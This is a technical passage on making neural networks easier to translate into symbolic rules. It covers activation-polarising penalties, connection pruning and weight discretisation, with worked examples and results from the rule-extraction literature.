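Single cuts were enough in an example from Huynh's *Extracting Symbolic Representations Learned by Neural Networks* (2012). The output of a network with three hidden units, trained on the splice-junction task, depended only on whether unit 2 was above 0.56 and whether unit 3 was above 0.67. Three rules and a default described the output layer, and replacing the hidden units with conditions on the DNA gave 17 rules. In one of them, G, T and G at positions 30, 31 and 34 mark one kind of junction. These letters belong to the pattern GTAXG that Blasig's unit 2 detected. The rules for the other kind of junction all contain the pattern YAG from Blasig's unit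 11. Huynh's rules therefore assign the two patterns to different kinds of junction, which supports the suspicion that Blasig's printed rules confuse two units.

### Ishikawa's penalty

If h is the activation of a logistic hidden unit, the hidden-unit penalty in Ishikawa's structural learning with forgetting is

λ Σ min(h, 1 − h)

The penalty is zero when a hidden unit's activation is 0 or 1, and largest when it is 0.5. Its slope is 1 below 0.5 and −1 above, so it pushes each activation towards the nearer end of the range with constant strength.

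Training can change the activation only through the weights, however. A small change in the weight on input x changes h by h(1 − h)x times that amount, so the penalty's gradient with respect to the weight has size λh(1 − h)x. This equals 0.25λx at an activation of 0.5, 0.09λx at 0.9 and only about 0.01λx at 0.99. If nothing else acts on the unit, going from 0.5 to 0.99 takes about eight times as long as going from 0.5 to 0.9, and going from 0.5 to 0.999 takes more than nine times as long as going from 0.5 to 0.99. The penalty soon brings activations near 0 or 1, but they must then be rounded to make the units exactly two-state.

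It is hard to tell how much this penalty contributes to the results of a whole extraction procedure. Ishikawa (2000) reports that successive regularisation, which finds the dominant rules first and the exceptions later, gives fewer and smaller rules on the mushroom, promoter and iris datasets, but this comparison tests the method as a whole. In *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz (2017) pursued the same aim in deep networks, using a penalty based on KL divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) to polarise the activations.

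### Steeper slopes

Raising the slope β of the activation function pushes hidden units towards two states without a penalty term. A logistic unit whose weighted sum minus its bias is z outputs 1/(1 + e^(−βz)), which lies between 0.05 and 0.95 only if z is within 2.94/β of zero. If the values of z are spread evenly between −3 and 3, about 98% of activations fall in that range at a slope of 1, 20% at 5 and 2% at 50.

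Larger weights and a steeper slope both saturate a unit (drive its activation close to one end of its range), but a steeper slope does so without changing the weights. This is useful when another penalty is holding the weights at −1, 0 and 1, as in the method of Duch and colleagues. Ishikawa's penalty can saturate a unit only by enlarging its weights or bias, which may pull the weights away from those values.

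### Noise on the hidden units

Adding noise has a similar effect because it makes intermediate activations unreliable. In *A structural learning by adding independent noises to hidden units*, Kurita, Asoh and colleagues (1994) added independent random noise to the input of each hidden unit during backpropagation. They showed that this shrinks the weights from the hidden units to the output units and that a "skeletal structure" emerges.

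A short calculation explains why this favours two-state units. Let the noise have standard deviation s and let v be the weight from a hidden unit to a linear output unit. If the noise is weak enough to treat the activation curve as straight, the noise shifts the output by about v·h(1 − h) times its own size. Averaged over the noise, the squared error becomes

error without noise + s² Σ v²[h(1 − h)]²

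The second part acts as a penalty, which training can reduce by shrinking v or moving h towards 0 or 1. With s at 0.5 and v at 4, the noise in the output has a standard deviation of 0.5 when the hidden unit is at 0.5, and less than 0.1 when it is at 0.95. Hidden units that the output depends on therefore tend to saturate, while the others lose their influence and become candidates for pruning.

Sabri and Kurita (2017), in *Effect of Additive Noise for Multi-Layered Perceptron with AutoEncoders*, found similar effects in deeper networks that included autoencoders (networks that learn to reproduce their own input). The weights leaving the noisy units became smaller, and the hidden units became sparser, with more definite outputs. These findings don't show how many rules it would take to describe the trained network.

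### The always-on unit

A unit that is on for every example satisfies all three methods. Its min(h, 1 − h) is zero, a steeper slope only brings it closer to 1, and noise hardly changes its output. Yet it carries no information about the input. If its weight to the next unit is v, it always adds v to that unit's sum, which is the same as lowering the bias by v. A rule condition based on it would always be true.

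Ishikawa's penalty can even create constant units. With small starting weights, a hidden unit's activations might all lie between 0.55 and 0.65. The penalty then pushes them all upwards, and only the training error can pull some of them back. After training, constant units are easy to find by computing each unit's activation on all the training examples, and easy to remove by folding their output into the biases of the next layer. Removing a unit this way does not reduce accuracy, but the network has trained with one fewer useful unit.

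### Rewarding distance

Huynh and Reggia (2009), in *Improving rule extraction from neural networks by modifying hidden layer representations*, proposed a term that depends on how much the activations vary between examples. The activations of all the hidden units for one example form a vector, and the term rewards distance between these vectors:

E₂ = −½ Σₚ Σ_q Σₖ (hₚₖ − h_qₖ)²

Here p and q run over the N training examples and k over the hidden units. The minus sign makes E₂ fall as the vectors move apart. Training minimises the usual error, multiplied by a factor very close to 1, plus λE₂.

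To find the gradient, take one hidden unit and one example p, and hold the unit's activations on the other examples fixed. The slope of the squared distances with respect to hₚ is

−Σ_q (hₚ − h_q) = −N(hₚ − h̄)

where h̄ is the unit's average activation over all the examples. Multiplying by the effect of the weight on the activation gives the slope for the weight on input xᵢ:

−N(hₚ − h̄) · hₚ(1 − hₚ) · xᵢ

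Counting each pair twice would double the result, which only rescales λ. Although E₂ compares every example with every other, computing it requires storing only one extra number per unit, the unit's average. In Huynh's measurements on the splice data, total running time rose from 3.3 to 7.7 seconds.

Training moves against the slope, so activations above the unit's average rise and those below it fall. This push is zero at the average, at 0 and at 1. For an average of 0.5, the factor (h − h̄)h(1 − h) is 0.024 at an activation of 0.6, peaks at 0.048 near 0.79 and drops to 0.005 at 0.99.

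The dividing point is the unit's average activation, so it changes as the unit does. If a unit is nearly always on, with an average of 0.9, and its activation for one example is 0.8, Ishikawa's penalty pushes that activation up. The distance term pushes it down, which makes the unit distinguish that example from the rest. If a unit is at 1 for every example, all its distances are zero, so the distance term gives no reward. It also gives no push, because each activation equals the average. The distance term therefore discourages always-on units from forming but cannot change one that already exists.

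E₂ can be rearranged as −N² times the sum of the units' variances, so it also favours units that are fully on for half the examples and fully off for the other half. Such a unit has a variance of 0.25, the maximum for an activation between 0 and 1. A unit that is on for only 10% of the examples has a variance of 0.09, even if it detects exactly the condition that a rule needs. Because each unit's variance counts separately, identical units lower E₂ as much as different units with the same variances, and only the training error makes the units differ.

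### Results on five data sets

Huynh and Reggia compared networks trained with and without the term. The tasks were to classify noisy waves (waveform), locate proteins in a cell (yeast), rank applications to nursery schools (nursery) and recognise splice junctions (splice). They did 100 runs on each data set, combining ten splits with ten sets of starting weights. Each split used 80% of the examples for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing the rules. In each run, both versions of the network had the same split and starting weights.

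They set λ to 0.00001 for waveform and nursery and to 0.00005 for yeast and splice. These small values were enough because E₂ sums over millions of pairs, and the weighted term still made up 5% to 30% of the total loss. After training, they divided the hidden activations into intervals, pruned small input weights and extracted rules with the help of C4.5.

| Data set | Rules, ordinary training | Rules, distance term | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, distance term |
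|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 70 | 42 | 85.17% | 85.51% |
| Yeast | 91 | 75 | 51.88% | 51.95% |
| Nursery | 192 | 137 | 87.89% | 87.45% |
| Splice | 567 | 268 | 91.97% | 90.36% |

Splice shows the largest gain and also the largest loss, 1.6 percentage points of accuracy. On that task the distance term also interfered with pruning. About 240 of the 482 input weights survived pruning after ordinary training, and 441 survived after training with the distance term. Huynh and Reggia consider this harmless for discrete inputs, because C4.5 finds the conditions for each hidden unit from examples rather than from the unit's weights. A method that translates the weights directly would have to handle far more connections per unit.

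The approach failed on a fifth data set, image segmentation, where accuracy fell as λ was raised to reduce the number of rules. The table omits this data set.

Huynh repeated the experiment in 2012, again with 100 runs per data set, and included image segmentation. He also tested a version that uses the class labels. It rewards distance between examples of different classes and penalises distance between examples of the same class, so each activation moves away from the overall average and towards the average of its class. The last column gives the results of running C4.5 on the data without a network.

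| Data set | Ordinary training | Distance term | Class-aware terms | C4.5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 70 rules, 85.1% | 14 rules, 85.2% | 9 rules, 85.7% | 78 rules, 77.3% |
| Yeast | 90 rules, 51.6% | 51 rules, 51.4% | 53 rules, 51.8% | 37 rules, 59.2% |
| Image segmentation | 38 rules, 91.6% | 32 rules, 89.3% | 26 rules, 91.9% | 30 rules, 95.7% |
| Nursery | 192 rules, 88.6% | 42 rules, 89.3% | 29 rules, 89.9% | 71 rules, 91.3% |
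| Splice | 90 rules, 90.2% | 79 rules, 89.9% | 27 rules, 90.9% | 40 rules, 94.3% |

The distance term looks much better on waveform and nursery in the rerun, and much worse on splice. Both works give the same λ for waveform, yeast and nursery, so penalty strength does not explain the larger reductions there. On splice, ordinary training produced 90 rules in the rerun instead of 567. This may be because the networks had different numbers of hidden units, since the number of input weights in 2009 fits a network with two, while the 2012 example has three. The distance term reduced the 90 rules to 79, but the difference was not statistically significant. The reduction disappeared when Huynh dropped all rules that led to the default class, which left 29 rules with ordinary training and 31 with the distance term.

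The loss of accuracy on image segmentation was significant, and the class-aware terms removed it. The loss may have come from rewarding even splits. With seven equally common classes, a unit that detects one class is on for a seventh of the examples and gets less than half the possible reward. The waveform results suggest the same. For four hidden units, the greatest possible average squared distance between two vectors is 2, and the term raised it from 1.63 to 1.95. A unit that did not split any of three equally common classes could contribute at most 0.44, or 1.78 for four units. Some units must therefore have split a class, and each such split may need extra rules.

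The rule counts understate the complexity of the rules for waveform, yeast and image segmentation, where the conditions are inequalities over weighted sums of the inputs. The waveform networks kept about 54 input weights after pruning, so a single condition on one of four hidden units involves about 13 measurements, whereas each C4.5 condition tests one. The experiments show that the distance term makes a given network easier to describe, but C4.5 was more accurate on four of the five data sets, all except waveform. On those four, someone who only wanted an accurate rule set would have done better without the network.

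Results also varied widely between runs. With the distance term, the number of waveform rules averaged 14, with a standard deviation of almost 14, and the smallest set had five. Training several networks and choosing between them on validation examples is therefore worthwhile.

### Vanishing gradients and timing

All these methods eventually weaken the error signal used in training. Backpropagation multiplies this signal by h(1 − h) whenever it passes through a logistic unit with activation h. The factor is 0.25 at an activation of 0.5 but 0.0099 at 0.99, so two layers of units at 0.99 reduce the signal to about a ten-thousandth. This problem, known as vanishing gradients, affects wrong activations as much as right ones. If a unit is at 0.99 for an example on which it should be off, the error changes its weights only about a twenty-fifth as fast as it would at 0.5.

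At the start of training, whether an activation lies above or below 0.5 depends on the random initial weights. Ishikawa's penalty pushes hardest at 0.5, so a large λ from the beginning would lock each activation into the side on which it happened to start. The remedy, as with the weight penalties, is to start with a small λ and increase it only as far as the error allows.

The factor h(1 − h) also explains why a steep slope almost stops training. A weight's effect on the activation is proportional to βh(1 − h). For an example whose sum is 0.5 above the threshold, this is 0.24 at a slope of 1, 0.35 at a slope of 5 and 0.0009 at a slope of 20. A moderate slope speeds up learning near the boundary.

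The distance term pushes only weakly while all of a unit's activations are close to 0.5, because they are then also close to the unit's average. The push grows as reducing the error begins to separate the examples. This partial delay may be why Huynh and Reggia could keep λ fixed throughout training. They still found that too large a value drives the vectors into the corners and lowers accuracy. In 2012, Huynh chose λ by raising it in pilot runs until accuracy fell by more than 5%. No single value worked best for all the data sets.

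### Saturation without a penalty

Many hidden units saturate during ordinary training. *Empirical Explorations in Training Networks with Discrete Activations* (Baluja, 2018) cites Weigend's 1994 observation that the activations of trained units often cluster near the extremes. Baluja found the same pattern in his tanh networks, which had four hidden layers of 50 units and learned to reproduce an image from pixel coordinates. When he sorted the activations into eight equal intervals, the two outermost intervals contained the most activations. In Huynh's waveform networks, ordinary training already reached 82% of the greatest possible separation, although quite a few examples remained in the interior.

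These observations partly reconcile Towell and Shavlik, who considered near-binary activations a mild assumption, with Craven, who pointed to graded ones. Most activations may well lie near the ends of their range, but a few in the middle are enough to require another interval and more rules, and the penalties matter mainly for those few.

Limiting hidden units to two output values can make a network less accurate, depending on the task and the number of units. Baluja trained such units using the slope of tanh in the backward pass (a form of straight-through estimator). On handwritten digits, a network with one hidden layer of ten two-level units reached 90.8% accuracy, against 93.6% with tanh. With 100 units, the figures were 97.2% and 97.7%. On a checkerboard pattern, a two-level network with two hidden layers of ten units reached 71.1%, against 97.5% with tanh, but with 100 units per layer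 it was slightly ahead. Extra units can thus recover the lost accuracy in classification, though each one must also be translated into rules. They helped much less when the target was a smooth surface. With two hidden layers of 50 units, the two-level network's error was 3.39, about 30 times that of the tanh network.

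## Pruning connections

Weight decay makes unnecessary weights small, but as Towell and Shavlik's example showed, small weights can still add rules. Pruning sets such weights to exactly zero and keeps them there. Each deleted connection removes a possible condition from the unit's rules and halves the number of input combinations that a search has to cover. If an input loses all its connections, no rule can include it, and whoever applies the rules no longer has to measure it.

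Ishikawa's constant decay also produces exact zeros, but it keeps pushing useful weights toward zero as well. Pruning involves deleting a connection, retraining the others, and keeping the deletion if the network still classifies accurately enough.

### Setiono's penalty

Lu, Setiono and Liu (1995), in *NeuroRule*, combined a penalty with a pruning procedure, and Setiono (1997), in *A Penalty-Function Approach for Pruning Feedforward Neural Networks*, tested the combination on standard problems. Each weight w adds two terms to the training error:

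penalty = ε₁w²/(k + w²) + ε₂w²

The first is the fading decay that Hinton describes, and the second is squared decay. Together they pull on the weight with a force of

2ε₁kw/(k + w²)² + 2ε₂w

Suppose k is 0.1 and ε₂ is a thousandth of ε₁. At a weight of 0.18, the first term pulls the weight towards zero with a strength of about 2ε₁, and the second hardly pulls at all. At a weight of 5, the first term's pull has dropped to 0.0016ε₁, and the second's has grown to 0.01ε₁. The first term therefore drives small weights to zero, while the second keeps large weights from growing indefinitely. Pruning needs both because it compares weights with a fixed limit, and few would fall below that limit if all the weights grew.

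### Two tests for a connection

Let w be a weight from an input to a hidden unit and v a weight from a hidden unit to an output unit. The hidden units use tanh, so their activations lie between −1 and 1, and the output units are logistic with targets of 0 and 1. On every correctly classified example, training has to bring each output to within a margin η₁ of its target. A second margin, η₂, is the extra error that a deletion may cause. The two must add up to less than 0.5, so that no output crosses the midpoint. A weight v can then go if

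|v| ≤ 4η₂

and a weight w can go if

|v × w| ≤ 4η₂ for every v that leaves the same hidden unit.

The 4 comes from the logistic curve, whose slope is never more than 1/4. Deleting v changes the output unit's sum by at most |v|, and therefore its output by at most |v|/4. If the inputs are 0 or 1, deleting w changes the hidden unit's sum by at most |w|. The slope of tanh is never more than 1, so the hidden unit's activation changes by at most |w|, and the output unit's sum by at most |v × w|.

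With η₁ at 0.35 and η₂ at 0.1, the limit is 0.4. A weight of 0.7 into a hidden unit with output weights of 0.5 and −0.5 gives a product of 0.35 in absolute value, so it can be pruned. A weight of 0.3 into a hidden unit with an output weight of 5 gives 1.5, so it must stay, even though it is less than half as large as the first weight.

This guarantee covers a single deletion. Ten deletions just within the limit could together move an output by as much as 1, which is why the procedure retrains the network after each round:

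1. Choose η₁ and η₂.
2. Train a fully connected network with the penalty until it reaches the required accuracy and keeps within η₁ on the examples it classifies correctly.
3. Delete every w that passes its test.
4. Delete every v that passes its test.
5. If no weight passes, delete the w whose largest product is smallest.
6. Retrain. If the accuracy is still acceptable, return to step 3. Otherwise restore the last acceptable network and stop.

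Step 5 ensures that every round removes at least one connection, so pruning continues until accuracy falls too low. The algorithm in the 1995 paper stops there. González and colleagues describe the restoring step in their summary of Setiono's method.

### From 86 inputs to seven

Lu and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on 1,000 artificial records of people with nine attributes, including salary, age, commission and house value. A known formula assigned each person to Group A or Group B using only age and salary. For instance, people under 40 belonged to Group A if they earned between 50,000 and 100,000. Commission was also somewhat informative, because only people earning less than 75,000 received any.

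The network had 86 true-or-false inputs, one constant input, four hidden units and two output units. Lu and colleagues kept pruning it while it classified more than 90% of the training records correctly. They report that 17 of 386 connections remained, although the layer sizes they give imply only 356 initial connections. Pruning removed one hidden unit and left the other three with four, two and five inputs. Searching the unit with five inputs covers 32 combinations, compared with 2⁸⁶ for an unpruned unit. The seven remaining inputs all concerned salary, commission or age, so the network no longer used the other six attributes.

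The pruned network classified 96.3% of the training records correctly. Lu and colleagues extracted four rules and a default from it that matched the original formula exactly, while the rule-making version of C4.5 produced 18 rules. On the eight formulas they report, the pruned networks had higher test accuracy than C4.5 on three and lower on four. On the five hardest formulas, the networks ended with training accuracies between 90.1% and 91.9%, so pruning had used up nearly all the error allowed. Lu and colleagues note that the networks were more accurate before pruning, and that a higher minimum accuracy would have preserved more of this accuracy but made the rules more complex.

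Setiono's 1997 tests covered three well-known kinds of problem. The contiguity problem is about the number of separate runs of 1s in a string of bits, the parity problems ask whether the number of 1s is odd, and the monks problems classify imaginary robots by six attributes. For many of these problems, Setiono obtained networks with fewer connections than earlier work had reported. The first monks problem tests whether a method can discard irrelevant inputs, since only three of the six attributes matter. Parity depends on every input, so a method can remove connections but must keep all the inputs.

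Fewer connections do not guarantee a sensible solution. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, show a network with too many free weights that learned two-bit parity, classifying all four training points correctly but in an unexpected way. This does no harm if the inputs can only be 0 or 1, because no other inputs are possible. With real-valued inputs, a pruning procedure that checks only the training points can leave odd boundaries between them, and the extracted rules will then describe those boundaries too.

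### Splitting a hidden unit

Some hidden units still have many inputs when pruning has to stop. Setiono (1997), in *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks by Pruning and Hidden-Unit Splitting*, replaces such a unit with a small network. Suppose the unit has 20 inputs and its activations fall into three groups, which the extraction method treats as three discrete values. The new network has the same 20 inputs, a new hidden layer and three output units, one for each group. Its training examples are the original ones, each labelled with the group that the old unit's activation falls into. Setiono then trains and prunes this network like the first.

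If each new hidden unit keeps five inputs, its rules are quick to find. Any new unit that still has too many inputs can be split in turn. Lu and colleagues stop when the units are small enough or when a new network no longer simplifies anything. Splitting can easily fail to simplify a unit that depends on how many of its inputs are on, since "at least 10 of 20" does not break down into a few conditions on five inputs each.

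Splitting adds another layer of intermediate conditions to the rules, and any errors of the new network add to those of the old one. Lu and colleagues needed splitting for only one problem, a genetic classification task with 60 attributes. Setiono applied it to real data from molecular biology and signal processing, and reported reasonably compact rule sets with high accuracy.

Kamruzzaman (2010) reused the penalty in *RGANN*, which starts with one hidden unit, adds more until the error on validation examples is acceptable, and then prunes with Setiono's formula. On breast cancer, wine and three other data sets, its rules were comparable to those of other methods in number, length and accuracy. Kamruzzaman also describes a way to avoid repeated retraining that Setiono and Leow had published in 2000 as FERNN. FERNN leaves the trained network unchanged, selects the hidden units that best separate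 the classes, divides each unit's range in two, and examines only the connections with large weights.

### Pruning deep networks where they are densest

Setiono's tests assume a single hidden layer. González and colleagues wanted a method for deeper networks and a way to check whether the rules recovered what the network had learned. They therefore used 20 known Boolean functions of six to 14 inputs. One was eight-bit parity, and a random generator built the other 19 from alternating ANDs and ORs. They simplified the functions so that every input mattered, which left no irrelevant inputs for pruning to discard. They then trained networks with three hidden layers of tanh units on every combination of inputs until the networks made no errors.

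They extracted rules with DeepRED, which Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen had published in 2016. It uses C4.5 to build decision trees from each layer to the next, rewrites the trees as DNF formulas and substitutes the formulas into one another. A condition on a hidden unit has the form "h > 0.32", and each such threshold needs its own formula in terms of the previous layer.

For each connection, the pruning method counts how many others have already been removed from the same sending unit and the same receiving unit. It tries removing the connection with the lowest count first, whatever its weight. This spreads the deletions evenly over the network, so that no unit keeps most of its connections. After each deletion, the program retrains the network. If accuracy returns to within 1% of the original, the connection stays out; otherwise the program restores it and does not try it again. González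 (2017), in *Reconstruction of Boolean Functions from Deep Neural Networks*, the thesis behind the paper, explains the choice of 1%. Allowing no loss left many more connections in place, while allowing 2% removed few extra ones.

Testing connections one at a time is slow. The network for the largest function had 846 weights, and each trial took at least 1,000 passes through the data. Together, the trials took about 85 times as many passes as the original training. Setiono's procedure saves time by deleting many weights per round, but it risks deleting too many at once. Prechelt calls choosing how many weights to remove per step an open problem. His method adjusts this number during training according to how the weights develop and how much the network's performance on new examples suffers.

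### Polarising the activations

González and colleagues also tried to make the hidden units two-state. For each unit they take the average absolute activation over all the examples, written a, and compare it with a target ρ of 0.99. The penalty is the KL divergence between the two, added up over the hidden units:

penalty = Σ [ρ log(ρ/a) + (1 − ρ) log((1 − ρ)/(1 − a))]

With natural logarithms, a unit with an average of 0.7 contributes 0.31 to the total divergence, one with 0.9 contributes 0.07, and one with 0.99 contributes nothing. The penalty strength λ starts at zero and rises in steps of 0.1, with 1,000 passes through the data after each increase. The process ends when the accuracy falls or the total divergence drops below 0.01. If the accuracy has fallen, the program restores the weights saved before the last increase.

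Like Ishikawa's penalty, this one does nothing to prevent always-on units. Averaging also hides exceptions. If a unit is fully on or off for 49 examples out of 50 and exactly in the middle for the last, its average is 0.98 and its penalty is only 0.003.

### The conflict between few connections and two states

González reports the state of all 20 networks after each treatment. The averages over the 20 functions are:

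| Treatment | Average absolute activation | Weights at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.71 | 0% |
| Pruning | 0.47 | 91% |
| Polarising, then pruning | 0.88 | 57% |

Pruning alone removed most of the connections but moved the activations towards the middle of their range. Polarising the activations before pruning kept them near the ends of the range but left about five times as many connections.

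González and colleagues explain that pruning concentrates the network's logic in fewer units, each of which then needs more intervals to describe it. Suppose, for example, that one unit in the next layer depends on "A or B" and another on "A and B". With two-state units, this takes two hidden units with two inputs each. But a single tanh unit with the sum A + B − 1 has activations of −0.76, 0 and 0.76 when none, one or both of the inputs are true. A threshold at −0.4 then gives "A or B", and a threshold at 0.4 gives "A and B". This unit replaces two and needs half the input connections, so a procedure that deletes whatever the network doesn't need tends to produce such units.

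The effect on the rules depended on how many thresholds DeepRED could use. When it could choose any thresholds, neither treatment substantially changed the accuracy of the rules, and both made the intermediate formulas much shorter. When it could use only the midpoint, zero, rules from networks that had only been pruned became clearly less accurate, while rules from polarised and pruned networks and from networks without any retraining did not lose accuracy significantly. Polarisation therefore mainly offset the loss of accuracy caused by pruning.

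For one of the functions, polarising and pruning the network reduced the number of conditions in the formulas for the first hidden layer from 35 to eight. The function is true if x₁, x₃ and x₅ are all true, or if x₂ is true and x₀, x₃, x₄ and x₅ are all false. DeepRED recovered it exactly from both the untreated and the treated network. In the untreated network, 28 of the conditions were in two long formulas that helped only to establish that x₅ was true. No formula in the treated network had more than two conditions. Polarisation had brought the units close to having only two states, but one unit in the second layer needed two thresholds, because the function was true when the unit's activation was above 0.88 or at most −0.99, and false in between.

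### The order of the steps

These results favour polarising the activations first and then pruning with the polarisation penalty still in force. González and colleagues did this, keeping λ at its last accepted value during pruning. They didn't try the reverse order or polarisation alone, so the experiment shows only that their order is better than leaving polarisation out. There is still good reason to expect pruning first to work less well, because it continues until no more connections can be removed within the permitted error. Making a graded unit two-state may then require a second unit that pruning has already removed, in which case accuracy would fall and the rise in λ would end almost at once.

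If several thresholds per unit are acceptable, pruning alone is the better choice because it leaves far fewer connections and the rules keep their accuracy. Setiono's approach works this way. In the salary example, two of the three remaining hidden units each had three groups of activations, which suggests that a shallow network pruned by a different method can also end up with graded units.

The 20 functions were small, free of noise and known in full, and the largest had 16,384 examples. Huynh and Reggia had found a similar conflict on real data eight years earlier, when their distance term interfered with pruning on the splice-junction task. They used a different penalty and pruning method, so the conflict probably does not depend on the details of either.

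### Learning from part of the table

González and colleagues also gave DeepRED only some of the input combinations and tested its rules on the rest. For comparison, they ran C4.5 directly on the same combinations. Rules from untreated networks did no better than C4.5. Rules from pruned networks did significantly better than C4.5 when 10%, 25% or 50% of the combinations were available, and at 25% they did better on 16 of the 20 functions. Rules from polarised and pruned networks also did better than C4.5 at all three levels, and at 25% they did so even when DeepRED used only one threshold per unit.

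The comparison favours the networks because they had trained on every combination before DeepRED was given only some of them, whereas C4.5 had no access to the missing cases, even indirectly. The results therefore show that pruning makes what a network has learned easier to recover from a few examples, but not that a network trained and pruned on a quarter of the data would beat a decision tree.

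Every version of the method failed on eight-bit parity when part of the table was missing. The rules were right on at most half of the unseen combinations, and they got worse as more combinations became available. Changing a single bit always reverses the answer, so every combination has the opposite answer to its nearest neighbours. A tree that generalises from those neighbours will tend to be wrong, and will be wrong more consistently when more of them are available.

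The networks themselves did better. In a separate test, González trained them on 90% of the combinations in the parity table, and they classified 92.3% of the rest correctly before pruning and 90.1% after. The weakness therefore lies largely in the tree builder, C4.5. It chooses one test at a time according to how well the test separates the classes. In the full parity table no single input separates them at all, so C4.5 finds no useful first test and returns the same answer for every case.

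Pruning did help with the full table. The only two acceptable reconstructions, with accuracies of 90.2% and 80.1%, came from pruned networks, in which each unit of the first hidden layer had only a few inputs. But pruning removed just 63% of the weights from the parity network, compared with at least 86% from each of the others. Even a perfect extraction in DNF would have been hard to read, since eight-bit parity takes 128 rules of eight conditions each. Zilke and colleagues had earlier built a parity network by hand in which no unit had more than two inputs, and DeepRED recovered its structure completely. González and colleagues had hoped pruning would give trained networks a similar structure, but it did not.

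### Signs of over-pruning

The clearest warning sign is a rule set that contains only a default rule. DeepRED produced such a set for a function of 12 inputs when it could use only the midpoint of each unit's range, both after pruning alone and after polarising and pruning. Always giving the more common answer is right on 87% of this function's examples, so accuracy alone might not raise suspicion. It is therefore worth comparing the rules' accuracy with the share of the most common class.

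The same function shows how pruning can delete a rule without breaking its accuracy limit. Two of its three AND rules have eight conditions each, and together they decide only 21 combinations that the third rule leaves open, or 0.5% of the table's 4,096. The procedure allowed a 1% loss of accuracy, so a network could lose both rules and still pass every check. If rare cases matter, the limit should apply to each class or known exception separately, as well as to the total.

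Over-pruning also shows in the activations. If they move towards the middle of their range from round to round, or if rules with one threshold per unit become much less accurate than rules with several, the remaining units have taken over functions of the deleted ones. Over-pruning can also show during retraining. González found that after some deletions the accuracy dropped steeply but recovered with enough training, while after others it stayed low from the start. A program that retrains too briefly will keep connections it could have removed, and one that measures accuracy only on the training examples may delete connections that new cases need. González and colleagues could use the whole table because they wanted an exact copy of a known function, but they recommend a separate validation set for other data.

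## Rounding, retraining and reading off the rules

A pruned network has few connections, but their weights can still be any real numbers. Discretising replaces each weight with the nearest of a few allowed values. This shifts every weighted sum a little, so a sum that was just above the bias can end up below it. The resulting loss of accuracy is the discretisation gap. Retraining can close the gap, but only if it can change the parameters responsible for it.

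### How rounding breaks a unit

Take a threshold unit with three true-or-false inputs, weights of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.4, and a bias of 1.0. Any two inputs add up to at least 1.1, and no single input contributes more than 0.7, so the unit computes "2 of {x₁, x₂, x₃}". Rounding the weights to whole numbers gives 1, 1 and 0, and the unit stops responding to x₃. Its output now depends on the bias as follows:

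- With a bias from 1 up to 2, the unit computes "x₁ and x₂". It is wrong when x₃ is on together with exactly one of the others.
- With a bias from 0 up to 1, it computes "x₁ or x₂". It is wrong when x₁ or x₂ is on alone.
- With any other bias it is always on or always off, and wrong on four of the eight input combinations.

The rounded unit therefore makes at least two errors whatever its bias, so retraining the bias alone cannot fix it. Retraining the weights can remove the errors, because a unit with weights of 1, 1 and 1 and a bias of 1.5 makes none.

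Adjusting the bias alone is enough to correct a unit when rounding has only changed the scale of its weights. For example, a unit with three weights of 0.6 and a bias of 0.9 computes "2 of 3". After the weights are rounded to 1, a single active input exceeds the bias, so the unit computes "1 of 3" and is wrong on the three combinations with exactly one active input. Moving the bias to 1.5 corrects all three.

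### What to freeze, and when

Suppose the broken unit has a bias of 1.5 and all its weights can change again. Input x₃ is on in both combinations the unit gets wrong, while x₁ and x₂ are each on in only one. In a logistic unit trained on all eight combinations with the cross-entropy error (a standard error function for classification), the gradient for the third weight is about 1.4 times as large as for each of the others. The third weight can therefore grow back past 0.5 and round to 1. If the program treats the zero as a pruned connection, the weight cannot grow back, so it is safer to keep rounded zeros separate from pruned ones until retraining ends.

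Freezing the bias and retraining the weights is riskier. With the bias fixed at its original 1.0, weights of 1, 1 and 1 are still correct for a strict threshold unit. But when only one input is active, the sum exactly equals the bias and a logistic unit outputs 0.5, so the next layer receives a signal that is neither on nor off.

The program can also round in stages. It rounds and freezes the weights closest to their targets, retrains the rest, and repeats until none are left. In the example, the two weights of 0.7 become 1, and only the third weight and the bias can still change. The result then depends on the slope of the activation function. At a slope of 1, the cross-entropy error is lowest when the third weight is about 2.4 and the bias about 2.2, so the unit is wrongly off when only x₁ and x₂ are on. This happens because sums near the bias give activations close to 0.5 at this slope,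 and training keeps enlarging the one weight it can change. At a slope of 5, the third weight settles near 1.15 and the bias near 1.6. The unit is then right on all eight combinations, and the weight rounds to 1.

Towell and Shavlik planned an algorithm that would alternate between ordinary training and rounding, so that the network would stay readable throughout. They note that McMillan, Mozer and Smolensky had taken a similar approach in 1991 that used only two groups of weights, one large and positive and the other zero. Towell and Shavlik expected two groups to be too few for many real problems. Alternating takes longer than rounding once at the end, but the remaining weights can adapt before too many are fixed.

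### Fitting a rule to the whole unit

The example unit broke because rounding treated each weight separately. In 1994, Alexander and Mozer instead compared all of a unit's weights with templates, each of which is the weight pattern of a symbolic rule. They measured how badly the nearest template t fits the actual weights w by

extraction error = 100% × ‖t − w‖² / ‖w‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. For weights of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.4, the best template with three equal weights has 0.6 in each place and an error of 5%. The best template that leaves out x₃ has weights of 0.7, 0.7 and 0, and an error of 14%. Comparing whole patterns thus leads to "2 of 3", which rounding each weight missed.

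Alexander and Mozer also advise checking the size of the template's weights, because small weights can leave activations in the middle of the range. With weights of 0.6 and a bias of 1.0, a logistic unit outputs 0.55 when two inputs are on and 0.40 when one is. The rule is correct about which side of the bias the sum falls on, but the next layer receives two similar values.

### The M-of-N algorithm

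Towell and Shavlik's algorithm, which they called MofN, derives its weight values from the trained network instead of fixing them in advance. It has six steps:

1. **Cluster.** For each hidden and output unit, put every weight in a group of its own and keep merging the two closest groups. Stop when no two groups are closer than 0.25.
2. **Average.** Give every weight in a group the group's average.
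3. **Eliminate.** Delete the groups that do not affect whether the unit is on or off.
4. **Retrain the biases.** Freeze the weights, raise the slope of the logistic function to 5 or more, and retrain the biases with backpropagation.
5. **Write the rule.** For each unit, state that the weighted count of true conditions must exceed the bias.
6. **Simplify.** Rewrite the result without weights, unless that would take more than five rules.

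The unit with a bias of 10.9 from the first section illustrates steps 1 to 3. Towell and Shavlik average its three large weights to 6.1 and its four small ones to 1.1. The small weights still never change the output, so step 3 deletes them. Checking this means testing 20 combinations of counts instead of 128 combinations of inputs.

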